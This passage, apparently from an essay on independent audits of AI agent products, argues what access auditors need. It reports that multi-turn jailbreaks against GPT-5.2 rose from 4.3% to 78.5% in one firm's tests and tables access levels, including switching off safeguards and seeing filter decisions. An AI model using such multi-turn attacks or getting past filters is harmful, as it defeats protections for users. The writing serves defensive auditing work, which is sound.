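Companies' own testers can make thousands of attempts without losing their accounts, switch off one safeguard at a time, and fix flaws before customers encounter them. An outsider can do little of this on a hosted product, but can test the assembled product that customers buy and measure what the company left out. After OpenAI released GPT-5.2 without figures for repeated attacks, the testing firm Promptfoo found that jailbreaks rose from 4.3% of cases to 78.5% when the attacker could spread the attack over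 several turns, VentureBeat reports. That test concerned jailbreaks, but many companies' injection results also lack figures for repeated attacks.

Between an ordinary subscription and a copy of the weights, there are several arrangements that a company could offer an auditor.

| Arrangement | What it would add in the supplier-list test | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, with written permission to use scripts | Enough runs to measure how often the records leave | Load on its servers; publicity about flaws |
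| Test account with complete traces, including filter decisions | Whether the model tried to send the records, and what stopped it | Details of the filters could leak |
| The same, with a fixed version and safeguards that the auditor can switch off | How much of the protection comes from each safeguard | The auditor can use a less protected product |
| Restricted access to the model's internals, through a special interface or on the company's premises | Whether stronger attacks exist than an outside search would find | Trade secrets could leak, though the auditor takes no copy of the weights |

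Casper and colleagues propose versions of the last arrangement, backed by legal duties like those of financial auditors, who routinely see confidential accounts. It is the most expensive to set up, but probably worth it for the few developers whose models run inside hundreds of other products. For most agent products, the second and third arrangements would offer the most benefit for the least risk. They would let auditors answer the questions that remain when a mailbox is empty, and a second team could repeat the test on a frozen version.

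An independent audit needs more than access. The agreement should let the auditor choose the scenarios, keep the attack texts from the vendor until the test is over, and publish the rates, whatever they are, after a fixed period for repairs. If the vendor can veto publication, only the good results will come out, and a customer comparing two audited products may see a difference that only reflects how many bad audits each company withheld.
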